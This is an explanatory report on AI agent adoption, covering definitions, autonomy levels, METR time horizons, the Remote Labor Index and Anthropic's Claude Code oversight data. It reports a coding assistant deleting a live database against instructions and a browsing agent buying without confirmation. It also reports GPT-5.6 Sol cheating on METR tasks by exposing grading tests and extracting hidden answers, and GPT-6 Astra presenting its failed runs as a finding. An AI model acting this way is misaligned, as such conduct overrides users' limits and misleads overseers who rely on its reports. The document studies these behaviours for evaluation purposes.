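# AI Agents: Expected Adoption to 2036 and What It Changes for Responsible Deployment

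## What an AI agent is and who is responsible for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited direct supervision. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a code editor, a payment system or a company's customer database. Almost every current agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots. While a person reads a chatbot's output and decides what to do about it, much of an agent's output goes to other software, which carries it out.

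Agents became common commercial products in 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in those two years. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or directly on a device, and thirteen are platforms companies use to automate office routines.

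### The loop

*A practical guide to building agents*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and written instructions. Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle customer refunds, a task that both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, mention in their advice to people who build agents. The shop rents the model from an AI company. The instructions contain the refund policy, including a rule that refunds above 200 dollars need approval from a member of staff. The tools let the agent look up an order, read a delivery record, issue a refund, write to the customer and pass the case to an employee. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

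1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, the instructions and a list of the tools. The goal is to settle the request within the policy.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured text that names the order-lookup tool and the order number.
3. Software outside the model runs the lookup and adds the result (one kettle, 45 dollars, delivered six days ago) to the text that the model receives next.
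4. With that result in view, the model chooses again. It may call for the delivery record, and after that for a refund of 45 dollars.
5. The loop stops when the model replies to the customer without calling a tool, or when the run meets an error or a limit on the number of turns.

A programmer sets the branches of a conventional refund program in advance. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the last result, so it may handle the same complaint differently tomorrow. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses these results, which give the agent "ground truth" about its progress. The agent's tool calls also differ greatly in their consequences, from looking up an order, which changes nothing, to issuing a refund, which moves money.

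### Two definitions and a case that divides them

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues in a group led from OpenAI, describes agentic systems as ones that can pursue "complex goals with limited direct supervision". It treats being agentic as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. The degree depends on four components: how complex the goal is, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can carry out the task without help.

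Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply, as any AI system "equipped with tools" that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. Anthropic wanted a definition it could apply to its own traffic, where it sees individual tool calls but often cannot see the customer's wider system.

A simpler version of the refund agent has only one tool. An employee types "refund order 1182, 45 dollars", the model turns this into a tool call, and the employee clicks to approve it. This is an agent under Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic explicitly allows for agents with minimal autonomy that do exactly what a person asks. It ranks near the bottom on all four components of Shavit and colleagues' scale because the goal is trivial, there is one tool, nothing unexpected can come up, and a person supervises the only step. Staufer and colleagues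 would leave it out of their index, which requires at least three autonomous tool calls and the power to change something on a computer.

Anthropic's usage has shifted too. Its earlier guide uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process, and "workflow" for those that follow a path fixed in code. A refund system that always looks up, checks and pays in that order is a workflow under the guide's definition but an agent under the 2026 test. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition in the research literature either. The broad definition is convenient for counting agents, but the narrower one is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a system that acts only when a person clicks raises few problems that older software did not.

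### Capability, autonomy and action space

Marketing often lumps together three distinct properties of an agent. Capability is how well the agent performs tasks. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The action space is the set of tools, data and systems it can use. If the shop moves to a stronger model, capability changes. If it adds a tool for editing customers' addresses, the action space grows. If it drops the 200-dollar rule, autonomy rises even though the model and tools stay the same.

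*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching. It has high autonomy but a tiny action space. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has a large action space but low autonomy. The paper's scale has five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies the scale to the shop.

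| Level | Person's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the case and asks the agent for a lookup or a draft reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent divide the case, and the employee can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the case, and asks the employee for guidance on doubtful damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when it is stuck or reaches a listed action, such as a large refund |
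| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case; the employee can read the log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who would approve every refund, so the scale has to be adjusted so that the shop's staff supervise instead.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what determines an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make independently of capability. Anthropic says it emerges in deployment from the model, the product and the user's habits of oversight, and supports this with usage data on its coding agent. Both can be right about the same shop. A designer may build a level 4 agent with an approval button, but an employee who clicks through 300 approvals an hour without reading them brings it close to level 5. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping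 as an open problem of level 4. It also limits the proposal in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* to score an agent's impact and oversight from its code without running it, because the code would show the approval step but not whether the employee reads the requests.

### Developer, deployer, user

Shavit and colleagues name three parties. The developer builds the model, which broadly sets its abilities and behaviour. The deployer builds and runs the larger system, writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts a particular run and gives it a goal. One company can hold two roles, and two companies can share the same role. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the app's maker are both deployers, and the customer who needs meetings arranged is the user.

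Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why responsibility is hard to assign. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to give the agent purchasing authority, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they propose seven practices as a starting point for a shared standard of care. They don't specify how to divide responsibility, because that depends on the setting. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic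 agent in a hospital may bear more responsibility than a layperson using a consumer app, in which case the app's deployer would bear more.

In the refund case, the shop has most of the control because it wrote the policy, connected the payment tool and chose the limit. The developer is responsible for how faithfully the model follows instructions. Unlike the user of a coding agent, who usually also supervises it, the user here provides no oversight and may be trying to cheat.

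### Four things that "adoption" can mean

How much this matters depends on how widely agents spread, and published figures measure at least four different things. Access means that an agent is available, for instance as part of the shop's customer-service software. Use means that somebody at the shop has given it tasks. Live deployment means that it handles real customers in daily operation. The share of work delegated is the fraction of refunds it settles. A shop can count as an adopter on the first three measures while employees still process nearly every refund.

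Staufer and colleagues cite a typical headline figure from a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Experimenting is a form of use, but the figure doesn't show how many of those agents were in live operation or how much work they took over.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

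A small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, then it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. It completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to show that the longest task an agent can complete with probability s has roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single answers, therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

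If the shop's agent gets each step of a ten-step refund right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of refunds without a mistake, and about 96 in every 1,000 contain an error.

Real agents break the assumptions in several ways, some of them helpful. For example, they can correct themselves. When a lookup fails, the model gets an error message and can try again with the right order number, so many mistakes never reach the customer. Retrying does not help when a step cannot be repeated or undone. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents on simulated customers, includes a case in which the customer authorises the exchange of a single item without knowing that the agent can issue only one exchange.

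Accuracy can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn, which needs no planning or outside knowledge. The best open model tested was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

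Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure per step rises or falls over a longer task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human, then revised this in 2026 to say that the risk declines as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual data cannot establish this decline. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk produces the same curve, because the hard tasks fail early and leave the easy ones. In Zhao's four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

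The 37% can be too pessimistic if mistakes are correlated, because mistakes that cluster in a few bad runs leave more runs clean. Correlation across cases is a bigger problem. If the model misreads the shop's rule on gift cards, it will probably misread it in every gift-card refund, and a second opinion from the same model will agree with the first.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, in over a million steps without a mistake. A separate model call handled each move, and the system sampled answers until one led by k votes. In the paper's simplified case, the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, so it wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). If p is 99% and the required lead is four votes, a flawless million-step run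 is about 99% likely. But the votes must be independent, and the right answer must be the most likely one. The team discarded malformed answers because these tended to signal shared errors. The method suits a puzzle with exact rules far better than a refund policy with an ambiguous clause.

An average success rate doesn't show this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency separately. It runs each task several times, calculates the task's success rate p, and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but the shop could safely use only the first, by giving it the tasks it can do.

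### What worked for chatbots

Responsible deployment of a chatbot meant testing its answers before release, filtering harmful content from users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and leaving any action to a person. A shop's chatbot could misstate the refund policy, but an employee still had to send the money. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often do damage when people act on their output, whereas agents can do it directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against its instructions, and OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

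An agent takes actions that a person would otherwise take. Testing and filtering are still necessary, but both relied on that person more than was obvious. Testers can grade a thousand chatbot answers one by one, but the tenth step of a refund depends on what the nine earlier calls returned, and live systems return results that no test included. A filter that looks for harmful text will not catch a call that pays 45 dollars to the wrong card, because the call contains no harmful text. The agent also reads messages and files from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

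OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake. It also advises them to keep a person in charge of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Higher test scores are a poor reason for that confidence, because Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose while reliability improved only slightly.

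## Two tests of what agents can do: METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Scores on both rose steeply in the year to November 2026. Both tests measure capability but not autonomy.

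### From test runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't count the agent's own working time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent gets right.

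*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.

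The agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools the people had. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix uncovers a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up.

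The last step, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary from a research institute that tracks AI progress, is a logistic regression. This fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

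p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. To find the horizon for another success rate s, solve for t:

t = h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, so the steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, according to METR's report as quoted in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points imply a β of about 0.82. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 94% chance of completing a task that takes a person five minutes, a 26% chance for an eight-hour task and a 9% chance for a 40-hour task. Its chance reaches 99% only for tasks that a person finishes in half a minute or less.

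METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. But deployers often need 99% reliability. A refund that takes an employee five minutes is far below a two-hour horizon, yet if GPT-5's curve for software tasks carried over to refunds, the agent would still get about 60 in every 1,000 wrong.

The curve also averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

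### Faster doubling on a changing set of tasks

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new set (confidence interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old set.

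Part of this acceleration came from a change in the test tasks. On the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. These shifts made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because a horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, comparing figures from different versions of the set can mislead.

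METR's task set then became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set had few very long tasks and the model completed most of them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

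Small decisions in the analysis now had more effect on the estimates. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its curve-fitting that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range. As before, most of the human completion times used to calculate the horizon are estimates.

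Models did much worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, a skill that METR (2026) had begun to test by September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5.

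The difference may come from reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models. A model tries a task many times, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check each attempt, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

But judgment has also improved. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while a year earlier all models were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast judgment is improving yet. On checkable work, however, METR (2026) was confident enough to call Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, mainly because of its performance in a constrained version of a public AI-engineering competition.

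Outside analysts have more confidence in the growth rate of METR's time horizons than in their length in hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much more sensitive, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would change every horizon by the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could be biased, however, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

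Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that doubling the time a task takes a human always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was 3.6 minutes, so some of the fast growth after 2023 took place in the range where difficulty barely rises. The objection is weaker for growth beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption.

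### How cheating changed one model's score

METR calculated three time horizons from one set of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

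| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The spread is so large because only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model appears to complete most of the longest tasks, its success rate barely drops across the task lengths METR tested, and the crossing point lies beyond the longest task. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours corresponds to more than 16 months of progress.

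Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants the work done within its rules. But cheating is worse than giving up, because an agent that tampers with the tests gives the company a result that looks correct. The 11.3-hour figure may also understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to finish the task without cheating. METR notes that the wording of the task and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a deployer may see a different rate.

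### Five years of growth from 40 hours

If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every d months, it will be 40 × 2^(60/d) hours after five years. The table converts this to working years of 2,000 hours each.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | 50% horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | About 8 working years |
| 131 days | 13.9 | About 310 working years |
| 3.6 months | 16.7 | About 2,000 working years |

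The growth rate affects the forecast far more than the starting point does. If today's figure of 40 hours is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true figure is about 17 hours, and every later milestone arrives about four months later at the fast rate and eight months later at the slow one. Using the fast rate instead of the slow one multiplies the five-year result by more than 250.

In the slow result, agents would complete about half of well-specified software projects that would each take one skilled person eight years. If the curve kept the shape it had for GPT-5, they would complete 80% of projects that take a person about a year and five months. Software work would change greatly even if progress elsewhere lagged far behind.

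A horizon of 2,000 working years is hard to interpret, because no person could finish such a task and so METR could not time one. Hundreds of people can complete a project of that size by dividing it up, but METR's measure is for work that does not split easily into independent parts. Ten years at the fast rate gives a horizon of more than 200 million working years. Long before that, the horizon would no longer correspond to a task that anyone could set or grade, although the models might still be improving.

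An exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowing. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. This is a reason for caution about the exponential too, since the same data fit both steady growth for decades and growth that levels off in 2028. The record is decent evidence that the trend will continue for the next two or three doublings, but weak evidence that it will reach the sixteenth. Still, Cotra's forecast proved too low within two months, so assuming an early slowdown has worked poorly so far.

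Even with a reliable forecast of the horizon, we would not know how much work agents could take over. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who have little background knowledge of a project. An employee who knows the code may need far less time for the same job, so a task rated at eight hours on METR's scale could take that employee less than a day. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

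### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), tests agents on real projects that freelance professionals were paid to do. An agent passes a project only if judges find its result at least as good as the professional's. The index's score, the automation rate, is the share of projects the agent passes. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields of work, according to a reader's comment beneath Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

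When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, equivalent to about 99 projects. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, so the choice among leading models made a twofold difference.

A pass-or-fail score can make progress look more sudden than it was. According to the reader's comment, 45.6% of the failures in the early results were due to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. An agent that improved from unusable drawings to nearly acceptable ones would not have scored any higher on the index, but a further small improvement might then have turned many failures into passes. For the same reason, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% can't simply be extrapolated. The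 rate also cannot exceed 100%, and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

An agent's time horizon is a poor guide to how well it does other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks on METR's set but passes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the agent passes if its work satisfies an automatic check. To pass a project on the index, it has to produce work that a judge considers at least as good as a professional's.

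Clients don't know in advance which projects an agent will pass, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean they could replace 41.3% of freelancers. If a client always tries the agent first, checks the result and hires a freelancer when it fails, they pay for the agent and the checking every time and for the freelancer 58.7% of the time. On average, the client saves money if the agent and the checking together cost less than 41.3% of the freelancer's fee. In October 2025 the limit was 2.5%, which would rarely have covered the time to open and inspect the files. This calculation assumes that failed work is worthless and that the client catches every failure. Clients who miss some failures accept bad work along with the saving.

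### Epoch's trial on its own work

Freelance projects come with a brief written for an outsider. Epoch AI instead tested agents on its own staff's work, which often depends on knowing how the organisation does things. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and the agents have to find the relevant context themselves. Epoch graded the results against the same requirements it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent.

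In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues treat this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. The percentage is also a poor measure of how close the agents are to passing, since they may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

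GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A check that the experiment had run and the report was complete would have missed this mistake. To catch it, someone who knows what the experiment was for has to look closely at a report that seems finished.

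Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although those two models lead Epoch's combined ranking of benchmark results.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes the result look somewhat worse for agents than it is. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once agents can do them, agents will keep failing what remains, even as people at Epoch delegate more and more small steps to them. The trial is good evidence that agents can't yet take over these larger tasks alone, but it doesn't measure how much time they save an employee who checks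 and repairs their work.

### Naam's objection: minutes on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between agents' performance on tests and at work is much greater than forecasters assume. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models handle tasks inside the two companies. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the real-work horizons at 80% success are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

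OpenAI agrees with Naam about the direction of the gap. According to Newsroom America, the company reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. The size of the gap is much less certain, because Naam compares the internal data with estimated horizons rather than ones METR measured. He takes a model's score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts it into METR hours.

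When Naam instead uses the most capable model available on 1 September, whose converted horizon is 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, about four times the gap for matched models. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI instead of the adjusted 16. The matched comparison is fairer because it compares the same models on different work.

One criticism that Naam answers is that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If one task in six is impossible, because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an agent must succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, tasks must be nine times shorter for 96% success than for 80%. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of a 33-fold gap. The effect is much smaller at 50% success, which makes the 50% horizon a better basis for comparing tests with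 messy work. However, companies get impossible requests too, and an agent that recognised them and said so would be more useful than one that tried anyway.

The main reply to Naam is that the two measures cover different tasks. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, precisely specified and scored by software. Employees hand over whatever they need done, including work that depends on earlier conversations or has no agreed standard of success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap does not refute its measurements. The gap does count against forecasts that treat METR's hours as the length of job an agent could take over in an ordinary workplace, and Naam and METR largely agree on this.

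They could still disagree about the future. If horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years with a doubling time of seven months. If they grow more slowly, the gap keeps widening and METR's chart becomes a worse guide to real work each year. Naam favours the second view because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is the most important part of the objection, but four months covers only about one doubling at the faster rate. Employees may also have given the newer models harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. Anthropic's data might help settle the question, but the company has released less detail than OpenAI and redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent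 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

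## Claude Code: how people supervise a widely used agent

METR's tests measure what agents can do when nobody steps in, but not how much freedom people give them at work. The best public evidence on that comes from programming, the first field in which agents spread widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and tests the result. When Anthropic sampled its customers' tool calls around the start of 2026, nearly half came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

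### The February 2026 study

Anthropic's study covered millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code supplied whole sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and when a person stepped in. The public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude, gave a broader but less detailed view. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and looked at each one separately. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, and Claude classified it.

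A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest turns grew longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

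Turn length rose smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is weak evidence, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are stronger evidence. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

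People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent sometimes stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

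### What 0.8% leaves out

The risk figures come from the public API, so they describe many companies' agents, not just Claude Code. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

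The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none but almost never missed one who was there. Reviews that take place later, inside a customer's own systems, would raise the true figure. People were less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

In a sample of this size, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. In practice they cluster. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times without making a permanent change, while a refund agent that looks up two records, pays the customer and sends an email makes at least one irreversible call in every four. Even if every irreversible call in the sample came from fields other than software, the average in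 those fields would be only about 1.6%, so the shop could not estimate its own risk from that figure either.

Counting calls also gives a file edit the same weight as a payment, and long coding jobs contribute far more calls than short jobs with higher stakes. Anthropic grouped similar calls and scored them from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. The riskiest group, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security tests. Calls in other high-scoring groups retrieved patients' medical records or changed live web applications. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, which would exclude a rare and dangerous use.

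### Have experienced users stopped supervising?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users are still supervising, and requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

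Other explanations fit the same data. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting. The approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had to start about five a day. Those heavy users liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

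About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which looks like supervision. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough to continue alone. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study, found that a typical session has about four turns. If 9% of turns end in an interruption, and turns are independent, nearly 70% of four-turn sessions would have no interruptions. Many of those sessions presumably went well, but the interruption rate can't distinguish them from sessions that nobody was watching.

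For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 40.2% said they let them run with little monitoring. The two shares total more than 100%, so some people do both, depending on the task. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One developer who had three hours to deliver a feature described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

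### Approval fatigue

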